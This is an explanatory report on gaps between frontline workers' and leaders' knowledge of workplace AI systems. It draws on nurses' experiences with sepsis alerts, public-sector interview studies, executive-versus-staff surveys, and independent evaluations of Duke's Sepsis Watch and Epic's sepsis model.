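# Frontline workers' and leaders' questions about AI systems, and what oversight misses

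## Who uses an AI system at work, who decides about it, and what can each see?

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in everyday work to score, sort, draft or advise. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse, call centres to suggest replies, and public agencies to check claims. Usually, one group builds the system, another chooses it, and a third works with it all day. Each group has different information about how well it works, and a fault that is obvious to one may go unnoticed by the others. Researchers in public administration, safety science and psychology studied versions of this problem decades before the current systems existed.

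Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts an example from Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years ago, Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that calls for early treatment. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, followed the protocol and told Hart to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and told him to give the fluids anyway, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a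 drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported problems with AI systems, later listed the episode as *Incident 1374*. The hospital's spokesperson would not discuss the case and the magazine does not name the alert's vendor, so we can only infer what the hospital's executives, the vendor and the builders of the alert's model knew at the time, though their positions allow a reasonable guess.

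| Position | Likely to know | Unlikely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The catheter, the patient's condition, the order and the reason for refusing it | Which data set off the flag, and how often such flags prove right |
| Charge nurse (here in the ward manager's place) | The flag, the protocol, Hart's objection | Whether the alert took the patient's kidneys into account |
| Hospital executive | Monthly alert counts, response times, the price of the contract | That two nurses argued over this patient, unless somebody reports it |
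| Vendor | How the hospital has set up the product, perhaps some usage figures | The catheter, and why the patient received dopamine |
| Model developer | The data behind the model and its accuracy in testing | That the event took place |

Hart is a *frontline worker*, someone who uses an AI system's output while dealing directly with patients, customers or members of the public. A *leader* has the authority to buy, approve, change or stop an AI system in an organisation. *Middle managers*, such as ward managers, work between the two. They pass instructions down and hear complaints, but can rarely alter the tool. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use. The *vendor* sells the system, and the *developer* builds it or the model inside it.

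One company is often both vendor and developer. A hospital can also be its own developer, as Stanford Health Care and Mount Sinai became when they brought AI work in-house. Sometimes a vendor builds its product around another company's language model, which puts one more organisation between the nurse and anyone who could retrain the model. News of a problem has to pass from worker to deployer to vendor to developer, and at each step somebody has to decide to pass it on. The worker has no control over the infrastructure. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) makes this point about software assistants, whose infrastructure the organisation controls.

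A *failure* is an output or behaviour of the system that is wrong or unusable for the task, whether or not harm follows. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, so it is unclear whether Hart's alert was wrong. If she did, an analyst counting correct predictions would score the alert as a success, even though the treatment that came with it might have filled her lungs with fluid. Either way, the alert was a failure because it was unusable for deciding how to treat her. It was also a *near miss*, because people caught the failure before it caused harm.

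Hart's refusal was an *override*, a worker's decision not to follow the system's recommendation. Some hospitals allow overrides only under certain conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* relays the account of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not consider her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved the override. If Hart had started the fluids at a trickle and charted the protocol as complete, that would have been a *workaround*, a way of getting the job done despite a failure, usually without telling anyone who could fix it.

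A *failure report* is a worker's account of a failure, given to someone who could act on it. An *escalation channel* is the route the report takes up to people with authority over the system. Hart's objection changed one patient's treatment, but it would have had to reach those people to change the alert. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, is adding a flag to its existing safety reports so that staff can mark whether an AI or an algorithm played a part, as Nicoleta Economou of Duke says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

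A single report proves little about a system. Several refusals, all involving dialysis patients, might be a *safety signal*, a pattern in reports or records strong enough to justify investigating a system for a hazard. Looking for such patterns is part of *oversight*, the measures, reviews and rules by which leaders, regulators or developers check a system in use. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) want hospitals to get better at tracking near misses as well as safety events.

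### From risk scores to agents

Duke's flag depends on a worker knowing that AI was involved, which can be difficult, partly because the term covers such different tools. Some models calculate a risk score from a patient's record and trigger an alert when the score passes a threshold. Chatbots answer questions in ordinary language. ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine introduced in 2025, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's records. Note-taking tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Agents* carry out several steps with little human input. At Mount Sinai in New York, an agent named Sofiya calls patients before a heart procedure to give instructions and answer their questions, and a pilot project in Utah uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions.

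Some systems combine these kinds. Shamim Nemati, a guest on Sepsis Alliance's *Are sepsis protocols ready for AI?*, describes a move from one simple risk model to a group of agents, in which one predicts sepsis, another acts as an infectious-disease doctor and a third acts as a hospital physician. Developers are discussing how such agents might draw up a care plan together. A nurse who disagreed with that plan would find it harder to tell which agent had gone wrong.

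The kind of tool affects how easily a worker can spot a failure. A worker has reason to doubt an alert for a patient who is plainly well, but little reason to doubt a fluent clinical note with one false sentence. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, warns hospitals about outputs that "appear plausible but are clinically inappropriate or biased".

Staff often know AI tools by other names. According to the magazine of the nurses' union National Nurses United, alarms for conditions such as sepsis are called "early warning system" or "advanced alert monitoring", and they appear in the same electronic health record that nurses use for everything else. The screen may not mention AI at all. The software can be even less visible outside hospitals. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig workers, quotes one who had heard of AI "but the company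 does not use it", and another who wished that companies would use AI to allocate orders along his route. Employees' uncertainty also affects surveys. Gallup used to ask US employees whether their organisation had implemented AI without offering "don't know" as an answer, which pushed people to guess. Kemp explains in *AI Use at Work Rises* that Gallup added the option in 2025.

### Discretion at street level

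The classic account of people in Hart's position, Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), predates this software. Lipsky used the term *street-level bureaucrats* for public service workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they do it, such as teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and health workers. A police officer decides whom to arrest and what to overlook, and a housing clerk decides whose file to look for first. Together, these decisions make up what the agency does, and Lipsky concluded that they "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

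Managers cannot eliminate this discretion by writing rules, because many situations are too complicated for a set procedure and the public wants officials to respond to the person in front of them as well as to be impartial. More rules do not help much, since a worker with a great many regulations has to choose which ones to apply. Managers and workers therefore have a standing conflict of interest. Managers answer for the results of the whole unit, so they try to narrow workers' discretion, while workers try to keep it because they have more cases than they have time for.

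Lipsky's example from the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former US soldiers, shows how this affects an organisation's records. Rules barred the hospitals from treating outpatients, except for "pre-bedcare" given to people about to be admitted. Few of the patients on the pre-bedcare lists were ever admitted. When the administration later permitted outpatient treatment, the lists shrank, and Lipsky inferred that doctors had been using the category to treat people who needed care but not a bed. An administrator reading the old figures would have thought these patients were waiting for admission, when the lists were largely a way to treat outpatients.

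Discretion does not always serve the public. Lipsky also describes Boston housing officials who made exceptions and mislaid files to help favoured applicants, many of them elderly and white, avoid a racial integration plan. A worker who departs from a rule may be protecting a client or acting on prejudice, and the departure alone is not enough to tell which.

Lipsky's theory needs two adjustments to fit AI at work. He wrote about public employees, and a call-centre agent at a private company may have far less freedom than a judge or a doctor. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* also objects that he paid too little attention to managers' discretion. The charge nurse in Henderson, for example, used discretion to press for the protocol despite an objection from the bedside.

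### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers describe a related gap between how people assume work should be done and how people actually do it. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, calls the assumptions, stated or unstated, *work as imagined* and the actual practice *work as done*. He traces the distinction to French ergonomics and a 1955 book by Ombredane and Faverge.

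Everyone imagines how work will go, including their own. A nurse begins a shift with a plan, notices within the hour that it will not work, and changes it. Plans are much harder to correct when other people will carry them out in another place at another time. Designers and managers, at what the field calls the *blunt end*, have to rely on information that is incomplete, late and partly out of date, and they get little feedback from the *sharp end*, where the work happens. They also have to imagine the conditions of the work. The order that Hart received, for example, made sense for a patient whose kidneys could cope with the fluid.

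Deb Quinto Capistrano is a nurse at Kaiser Permanente San Francisco, where a scoring tool in the health record estimates how much nursing each patient needs. According to Capistrano, the tool counts patient education only when a discharge is under way, although she teaches patients from the day they arrive. Most of that teaching is left out of the score, and her unit gets no extra time or staff for it.

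Hollnagel and Clay-Williams value the terms "work as imagined" and "work as done" because they let people compare the two without concluding that the people doing the work are right and the planners wrong. Hollnagel advises treating the difference as information about how the work gets done. He also points out that organisations look closely at work as done after an accident, when an inquiry is often compulsory, but hardly ever when things turn out well. A near miss counts as turning out well, so unless someone reports it, nobody has to ask how the patient escaped harm.

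### One patient and the average

An executive deciding whether to keep a sepsis alert wants to know how often it is right, whereas Hart wanted to know about one woman. Psychologists were already arguing over this difference in the 1940s. In 1942, Gordon Allport argued that a particular delinquent from a broken home either will or will not reoffend, for reasons in his own life, so it is wrong to say he has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents do. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl accepted that cases are unique but mostly favoured statistics. He held that for questions with a few possible answers and a fixed body of data, a statistical rule would predict at least as well as an expert's judgement.

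Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, shows why this is true almost by definition. Let x stand for everything the rule takes in about a patient, and let y be the outcome: 1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not. The rule must give the same prediction, p, to all patients with the same x. Suppose that the event happens to a fraction q of them. If the penalty for each prediction is its squared error, (p − y)², a common measure called the Brier score, then the average penalty for the group is

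q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is smallest when p equals q. The best prediction for each member of the group is the rate for the whole group. Under a different penalty the best p may change, but it still depends only on q and on the penalty. Anyone who agrees to judge predictions by their average score has therefore already settled that the statistical rule will win. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*.

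Now suppose that 1,000 patients share the same x, which doesn't record that 20 of them are on dialysis. If fluids help the other 980 and harm these 20, the instruction to give fluids is right 98% of the time. That figure is true, and an executive may read it, but it doesn't help a nurse who is standing beside one of the 20.

Meehl illustrated the difficulty with a well-known example. A table predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, as he does on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A human observer can notice the leg and correct the forecast. Meehl argued that people who claim to spot such exceptions should have their record checked too: "We have now to study the success frequency of the clinician's guesses". This is fair, since a nurse who finds an exception in every second patient may do worse than the table.

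Meehl's test, however, assumes that the expert and the rule have the same data, which is not the case on hospital wards. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, and mentioned how patients walk and answer questions. Recht adds that, to the person affected by a decision, its effect on them matters more than its average effect. Meehl's test still applies to nurses despite both points, but a hospital can run it only if it records the worker's reason for every override and what happened to the patient afterwards.

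## How do frontline workers' questions about AI differ from their leaders'?

Adam Hart, a nurse, objected to the sepsis alert because of one woman's kidneys. An executive who heard only that he had resisted an AI tool might have thought he feared for his job or didn't understand the software. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues found in *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024) that leaders and developers in US public agencies explained their staff's doubts in much this way. The frontline workers in the study mostly talked about other things.

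"Studying up" is an anthropologist's phrase for research on people who hold power. The researchers held 90-minute sessions with 16 people from three agencies that run social services such as child welfare. Six were agency leaders, six built or evaluated AI tools in-house, two were "frontline leaders" (equivalent to middle managers), and only two were frontline workers.

### How leaders explained their staff's objections

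Most of the leaders and developers wanted their agency to use more AI, and they saw staff doubts as something to overcome. One developer said staff feared an algorithm would replace them, and that the fear persisted "no matter how much we voice that" the tool was only meant to inform their decisions. This developer thought staff had picked up exaggerated ideas about machine learning from popular media. A leader said it was hard to convince "non-data people" that predictive analytics had merit. Another developer hoped to win staff over by measuring how accurate and fair their own decisions were, to show them that they too were following a kind of algorithm.

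The frontline workers had tried new tools in pilots, and one was tired of hearing that staff only had to push a button. A predictive model needs the same facts about every case, recorded in the same way, and someone has to enter them. Offices differ in which facts they record, so a statewide tool can mean extra data entry for many of them. The worker called this "death by a 1,000 cuts" and said that people who couldn't see why it was hard did not understand the job.

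A developer at a different agency backed up this complaint. A researcher there had warned that a new tool would add to frontline workers' data entry. Colleagues suggested software to fill in the fields automatically, but the development team could not build it because another group controlled the data-entry system.

The other frontline worker had piloted a tool for deciding whether children in care could go home to their parents. This worker expected lawyers to cite the tool in court as evidence that a family "would probably be just fine", even when caseworkers knew of drug use or violence in the home. A lawyer could then use a score that the developers meant to help caseworkers decide to challenge their judgement instead.

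Leaders also worried about scores being used in court, but they feared lawsuits against the agency, while the caseworker feared that a child would go back to an unsafe home. Attorneys had advised some leaders not to build new decision tools at all, because an opponent could use the output in a lawsuit. One leader tried to "stay away from the attorneys" because they considered only the risks and never the benefit to families.

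The agencies consulted staff, but usually late. Developers asked frontline leaders whether the variables with the most weight in a model made sense, and they asked frontline workers to try a tool that was nearly finished. The workers wanted to be involved earlier, when the agency was deciding what the model should predict and whether staff could disregard it. One said that colleagues in the pilot were running the tool without evaluating it. They may have been afraid of insulting the developers, short of time, or unsure what feedback the developers wanted. A leader who heard no complaints from such a pilot could easily assume that the staff approved of the tool.

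The study included only two frontline workers, both chosen by a contact at one agency, which is too few to represent the frontline staff of three agencies. The leaders may have been right that many of their other staff feared replacement. However, the agency had already consulted these two workers about its tools, and the leaders still did not mention their concerns.

### A list of questions without names

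For *The Situate AI Guidebook*, the same research team (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) asked 32 people what questions an agency should discuss before it builds or adopts an AI tool. Seven were agency leaders, seven were developers, analysts or researchers, seven were frontline workers, and 11 were advocates for the communities the agencies serve. The team could reach only a few frontline workers through the agencies, so it added social work students who had previously done the job. The two projects share some interviews, so the guidebook does not independently confirm the other study.

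The result was 132 questions in four groups:

- **Goals and intended use (52 questions).** "Will this tool help us better allocate (scarce) resources?" "What additional problems might this create elsewhere in the system?"
- **Societal and legal considerations (38).** "Can we agree on a definition of fairness and equity in this context?"
- **Data and modelling constraints (18).** "Has the data been consistently collected?"
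- **Organisational governance (24).** "Is there sufficient buy-in from middle managers and executive support?"

The paper gives no basis for crediting the question about scarce resources to a leader or the one about consistent data to a caseworker. Each participant suggested questions while a researcher took notes on a shared board, and then commented on what earlier participants had produced. Between sessions, the researchers merged similar questions, reworded them and sorted them into groups. A question on the final list may therefore have been suggested by a frontline worker, supported by a leader and worded by a researcher.

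The paper does link some of the concerns behind the questions to people's roles. An analyst worried about an "unexamined belief that an algorithm is always an improvement". A developer recalled leaders asking for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The leaders saw it as "this cool thing we could do", while the developer foresaw more referrals than the agency could investigate. These disagreements are between leaders and technical staff, so they offer little evidence about frontline workers.

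The guidebook also recommends who should attend each discussion. Frontline workers are on the minimum list for three of the four groups of questions. For the fourth, data and modelling, the minimum is AI practitioners alone. If an agency kept to that minimum, no one who collects the data would be present to discuss whether staff had collected it consistently, a subject one frontline worker had raised in the interviews.

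The list's wording favours the agency's point of view. "We" usually means the agency, while its frontline workers are "they", as in "How do front-line workers perceive the algorithm?" The 132 questions include some about training and whether workers know what information the tool can access, but none about what a caseworker should do when the output is wrong about a particular family, or who is responsible for the result. This is partly because the guidebook is meant for meetings held before a tool exists.

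Frontline workers might not raise these questions even if they attended the meeting. One frontline participant said that social workers tend to avoid confrontation: "we are our clients' best advocates but not for ourselves". The participant suggested that frontline workers first meet separately, write down their concerns and have someone present them to the larger group. The participant also wanted attendance to be compulsory, because busy staff would skip a voluntary meeting and those who came would not be typical.

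### The questions in pairs

The table below combines the two projects. The pairs are generalisations, and no participant stated them side by side.

| Subject | A leader's question | A frontline worker's question | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Does it save time overall? | How much do I have to type in to make it work? | A leader who spoke of using resources more efficiently; the worker who complained of data entry |
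| Accuracy | Are results better than before we had it? | What do I do when it is wrong about this person? | A guidebook question about comparing the tool with current practice; the worker's example of a family that was not ready |
| Blame | Could somebody use the scores to sue us? | Who takes the blame if I go against the score, or follow it, and someone is hurt? | Attorneys' advice to leaders; the worker's fears about court |
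| Objections | How do we convince staff? | Do the people who chose this know what my job involves? | Statements from both sides in the interviews |
| Consultation | Have staff tried it? | Is it too late to change what it predicts? | Leaders' accounts of pilots; workers' wish for an earlier say |

The paired questions about time and objections have the strongest support, because both workers and leaders said nearly these things. The worker's question about blame has the least support, because it relies on an inference. The caseworker feared that a court would prefer the score to a caseworker's judgement, which doesn't establish that caseworkers fear punishment for disagreeing with the score.

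The questions in both columns are reasonable. A tool that saves 100 caseworkers ten minutes a day but adds half an hour of work for 20 others still saves time overall, so a leader and one of the 20 could disagree about whether it saves time and both be right. A leader goes wrong by assuming that a tool that saves time overall also saves time for each worker. The two accuracy questions reflect the same difference as the one between Hart and his hospital's executives.

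### Surveys of executives and staff

Interviews with so few people cannot show how common the contrast is. Surveys reach far more people, but most of those that compare executives with staff come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

The Harvard Business Review article *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong* (Lovich, Meier and Taylor, 2025) reported the widely repeated finding that 76% of executives thought their employees were enthusiastic about adopting AI. Only 31% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) said they were. According to Business Report's *How leaders can gauge their team’s attitude for AI*, the same article also found that 80% of executives believed employees' views shape decisions about AI, compared with 27% of individual contributors.

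In the first pair, executives were describing their workforce as a whole and staff were describing themselves, so the article's conclusion that leaders are "more than two times off the mark" does not follow. If 60% of the staff at every company were enthusiastic, every executive could truthfully say that employees were enthusiastic. The survey would then show 100% of executives and 60% of staff reporting enthusiasm, with nobody mistaken.

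Even so, some of the executives were probably wrong. Suppose a workforce counts as enthusiastic when more than half its staff are enthusiastic, and that all workforces are the same size. If 31% of all staff are enthusiastic, fewer than 62% of workforces can qualify, because half the staff in 62% of workforces is already 31% of all staff. Since 76% of executives claimed to have an enthusiastic workforce, at least some were mistaken, provided that the executives and the staff came from similar companies. The second pair is easier to interpret because both groups were judging the same thing, though staff may not always know when their views have influenced a decision.

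Lovich and colleagues report in Harvard Business Review that the survey, by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), covered 1,400 US employees. They also report that "employee-centric" organisations are seven times more likely to succeed with AI. BCG has a commercial interest in that finding because it advises companies on adopting AI and helps them change how they work. The finding is also only a correlation, and companies that are well run in general may both listen to staff and do well with AI.

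The American Society of Employers' *The AI Enthusiasm Gap* has since credited the same 76% and 31% figures to a different report, based on feedback from more than 94,000 employees. This is probably a misattribution, but a leader who saw both versions might think a much larger survey had confirmed the first.

UKG, which sells software for managing staff, pay and schedules, published survey results with the research firm Workplace Intelligence in December 2026 that show a starker contrast. The survey covered about 7,400 frontline employees and 1,770 executives in ten countries. *Gen Z workers ready to quit over AI* (Blake, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that 91% of executives said AI was making frontline jobs easier, while 65% of frontline employees said it had made their job harder. Both groups were judging AI's effect on frontline work, so this comparison is fairer than the one about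 enthusiasm.

Two other figures are more relevant to oversight. Fifty-nine per cent of the frontline employees said their employer had never asked how AI was affecting them, and half said the company had no idea. The 59% is especially useful because it concerns whether something happened, although employees may forget a questionnaire. If it is roughly right, many executives who say AI makes frontline work easier are basing that on something other than what the workers told them.

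UKG sells AI products to the employers it surveys, so it stands to gain if they conclude that they are using AI badly and need a better system. Its message was more positive about AI a year earlier, when Russell's *Survey*, written for a retail trade magazine, reported that 41% of frontline workers who used AI were burnt out, compared with 54% of those who did not. In the 2026 study, 49% of frontline AI users said that AI had increased their workload and contributed to their burnout.

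The earlier result compares two groups, while the later one relies on workers' own view of the cause, so together they don't show a reversal. Among the 2025 figures, Russell's overall burnout rate of 76% cannot be the average of 41% and 54%, so it must rest on a different question or a looser definition. UKG also uses "frontline" more broadly than a hospital or an agency would. Its *More Perspectives from the Frontline Workforce* (2025) applies the term to people who must be physically present to do their job, including those who manufacture products and some who never deal with the public.

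Asana, which sells software for organising work, found a similar divide in the autumn of 2026. According to Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026), leaders had a far more positive view of how well AI was working than their staff did, and the divide nearly doubled in large organisations. This might be because leaders there are more distant from their staff, or because large organisations buy different tools.

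Not all commercial surveys find reluctant staff. In Gartner (2025), 65% of employees said they were excited about using AI at work, about twice the share of enthusiasts in BCG's survey. The two questions differ, since a person can look forward to using a tool and still dislike how the company is introducing it. Executives often blame poor results on staff resistance, but Gartner, which sells them research and advice, largely blames their haste in introducing AI. In its July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, 37% did not use AI that was available to them because their co-workers were not using it, a reason unrelated to job loss or technical ignorance.

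### Are staff mainly afraid for their jobs?

The agency leaders' main explanation can be checked against a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries, reported in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026). Of those surveyed, 63% had frontline roles. Only 16% of AI users and 23% of non-users were concerned about job security. More than 70% were concerned about security and privacy, more than half thought that bias could be a serious problem in their field, and 45% of users worried about the accuracy of generative AI.

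Based on these figures, a leader who assumes that a doubtful employee fears replacement will usually be wrong. But the evidence is limited because the agency leaders were mostly talking about risk models the agency had built for its staff, while this survey focused on generative AI such as ChatGPT, which many workers had started using on their own. The fieldwork was also more than a year and a half old when the paper came out in November 2026, and concern about jobs may have grown since.

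The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. People who take online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than the average public employee. The questionnaire was in English everywhere, including Poland and Spain. Most of the authors work or have worked at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, and two list pattrn.ai as an affiliation.

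The survey compared people who supervise others with those who don't, rather than executives with staff. Among supervisors, 73% were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with 60% of non-supervisors. Among those who used generative AI, 85% of supervisors and 75% of non-supervisors said that it made them more productive. These gaps are in the same direction as those in the commercial surveys but much smaller, perhaps partly because supervisors are close to the work themselves. About a third of the American respondents and half of the South Africans supervised somebody, so few of the supervisors can have been executives.

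Around 80% of the generative AI users in this survey reported a positive effect on their productivity, which seems to conflict with UKG's finding that 65% of frontline employees think AI has made their job harder. One possible reason is that a worker who uses a chatbot to draft emails can stop when it doesn't help, while a shop assistant whose schedule comes from an AI system cannot. Neither survey tested this. Another possibility is that workers produce more but also have to work harder. Nearly a third of the public sector users said that generative AI had increased what was expected of them.

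All of these surveys, like Gallup's, depend on people knowing when they are using AI. None of them counted failures, and an employee's worry about accuracy doesn't show how often the tool was wrong.

### Disagreement among leaders, and among staff

People in the same position often disagree about AI, even though the paired questions suggest two camps. Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes interviews in which some executives felt unable to keep up with AI while others thought it was moving more slowly than people believed. Many in the second group made IT decisions. They warned against hype, and some felt colleagues cast them as opponents of AI. A venture capitalist with similar views said, "We forget how much of the magic is actually put together by people."

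*Managers and Executives Disagree on AI—and It’s Costing Companies* (Korst, Puntoni and Tambe, 2026) found that middle managers at large US companies were more cautious about AI than the executives above them and saw a lower return on the money spent. The paper attributes this to managers' different roles, time horizons and experience with AI. Middle managers have to make the tool work in daily operations, so they ask about results, as leaders do, but also hear workers' questions about individual cases. Hearing those questions does not mean they reliably pass them on. A frontline worker in the agency interviews thought that people in leadership positions could forget what it was like to spend the day "putting out fires".

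The developers in those interviews also disagreed among themselves. One was wary of using algorithms for decisions about people with little power and had spent years asking colleagues whom their tools were for. The colleagues were tired of hearing this developer say, "This seems to be all about us–what works for us."

The pairs also assume that a leader has chosen the tool, which is not always true. Among EU respondents to the public sector survey, 65% used generative AI but only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in AI in UK public services. Some described council staff using ChatGPT "secretly" and pasting in confidential case notes. Leaders cannot ask whether a tool saves time if they don't know that staff use it. Sometimes neither workers nor leaders know that their software uses AI. Participants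 at a US city agency told Kawakami and colleagues that vendors had added AI features to existing software through updates without informing the city. One participant was trying to document where the city's departments now used AI.

People's questions also change with use. At the North Carolina Department of Transportation, Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, surveyed employees before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. They analysed the answers of 124 people who completed both surveys. The paper reports worries separately for the 103 people whose attitude to Copilot held steady or improved and the 21 whose attitude cooled. Taken together, the figures imply the following changes:

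| Worry | Before the trial | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 74% | About 44% |
| Jobs or skills | About 18% | About 44% |

Average ratings of Copilot's usefulness also fell, from 3.85 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. Of the 19 people who began as its keenest supporters, 13 became less enthusiastic, while 14 of the 35 sceptics became more positive about it.

After training, weekly guidance and two months of practice, more of the transport employees worried about jobs or skills than at the start. This does not fit well with the view of some agency leaders that staff worried about their jobs because they did not understand AI. However, the category of job and skill worries includes over-reliance on the tool and the loss of critical thinking as well as changes to the job itself, so the increase may have little to do with fear of replacement.

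The researchers measured opinions, not errors, so the drop in worries about accuracy doesn't prove that Copilot was accurate. The department had told staff to use Copilot only for low-risk tasks and to check its output. Staff also used it less than they had expected for charts and data, where a mistake could matter more. Some may have stopped worrying about accuracy because they had stopped giving Copilot the work it did badly. Only 12 of the 124 participants were executives, too few to compare usefully with the rest. Many participants had office jobs with little public contact. One of the three authors works for the department.

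In at least one case, a leader asked the question that the table lists for frontline workers. A director at a public agency opposed a model the agency had built to score the risk in reports of child maltreatment. The director belonged to a minority group, had been a teenage parent and had once come to the attention of child services. According to a manager of the agency's AI developers, the director wondered what the algorithm would have done to the director's own family and assumed it would not have helped. The manager thought the score would probably have been very low and would have worked in the family's favour. Both were guessing, but the director had the authority to act on the guess, and the agency never used the tool.

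## What failures did hospital staff see that managers and vendors did not?

Surveys record people's opinions of AI at work. To find out what goes wrong, researchers have watched hospital staff use AI systems or compared the systems' outputs with patients' records. The best-known of these studies cover older tools, which hospitals used between about 2018 and 2022, but they show in detail what staff knew about a failure, whether anyone who could act on it found out, and what changed as a result.

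### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

In 2016, Duke Health's leaders set up a team of statisticians, data scientists, engineers and clinicians, according to Sendak, one of the developers. The team built Sepsis Watch, which estimates how likely a patient in the emergency department is to develop sepsis. It uses deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from past cases instead of following rules people wrote. From 5 November 2018, Duke's rapid response nurses, who usually help patients who suddenly get worse, reviewed its output and relayed its warnings to the emergency doctors.

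Some doctors were indifferent to the warnings or suspicious of them. They asked why the AI had flagged a patient for extra attention, and Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, could not tell them. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she says in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The tool also upset the usual hierarchy between doctors and nurses, since a nurse from another unit was now telling an emergency doctor which patient to look at. PS News (2023) describes this change in hierarchy as a major issue in the two-year study that followed.

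That study was *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's 2020 report from the research institute Data & Society. They call the nurses' response *repair work*, because the nurses had to mend working relationships that the new tool had damaged. The nurses thought about how to present a risk score to each doctor, drew on what they knew of the team's schedules, and developed new routines that made doctors more willing to accept the warnings. Elish and Watkins argue that organisations undervalue such work because they think of innovation as something developers do before a tool arrives.

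A count of warnings and treatments would leave all of this out. An executive could credit the model for early antibiotics even if the doctor would have ignored its warning without the nurse. The omission matters most when another hospital wants the same tool. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on patients from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Such a test can show whether the predictions remain accurate elsewhere, but the second hospital will also need people who can persuade its doctors to act on them.

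At Duke, the nurses' knowledge could reach the developers in two ways. The project team worked out the workflow with the rapid response nurses in the months before the launch, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*. The developers also worked with an anthropologist, Madeleine Clare Elish. For an earlier paper (Elish, 2018), she had spent about 20 hours interviewing technologists, clinicians and administrators, and about 15 hours observing in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit. She also co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with the developers. Her closeness to the team probably made it easier for the nurses' account to reach them, though it also made her less independent.

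Sarro later discussed the nurses' role publicly with William Ratliff, an innovation manager on the project, at Data & Society's event *Disruption and Repair*. The nurses changed how people worked, and WIRED gives the nurses much of the credit for Duke's decision to keep using the tool.

### Epic's sepsis model

Duke built its own tool and could decide who would monitor it. Many other hospitals got theirs from Epic Systems, whose electronic health records were used by more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

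In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model. They checked its scores against almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random guessing would get 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%.

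The figures differ largely because of cases that clinicians had already spotted. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores from patients whose alert came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in essence built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis was of little use to hospitals or patients. A nurse who received an alert for a patient already on antibiotics could have reported much the same problem to Epic.

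Nurses, however, could see only part of the problem. The model sent an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it also missed two-thirds of the patients who did have sepsis. Suppose that 180 out of 1,000 patients trigger an alert, of whom about 22 have sepsis and 158 do not. If those 22 are a third of all the cases, the model misses another 44. Nurses who answer the alerts will soon notice the false alarms. They are much less likely to notice a pattern in the missed cases, which trigger no alert and are spread over many wards and shifts.

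Complaints from ward staff could have revealed the false alarms, but probably not how many patients the model missed. The full extent of the failure became known because researchers had access to a hospital's records and published their findings in a medical journal.

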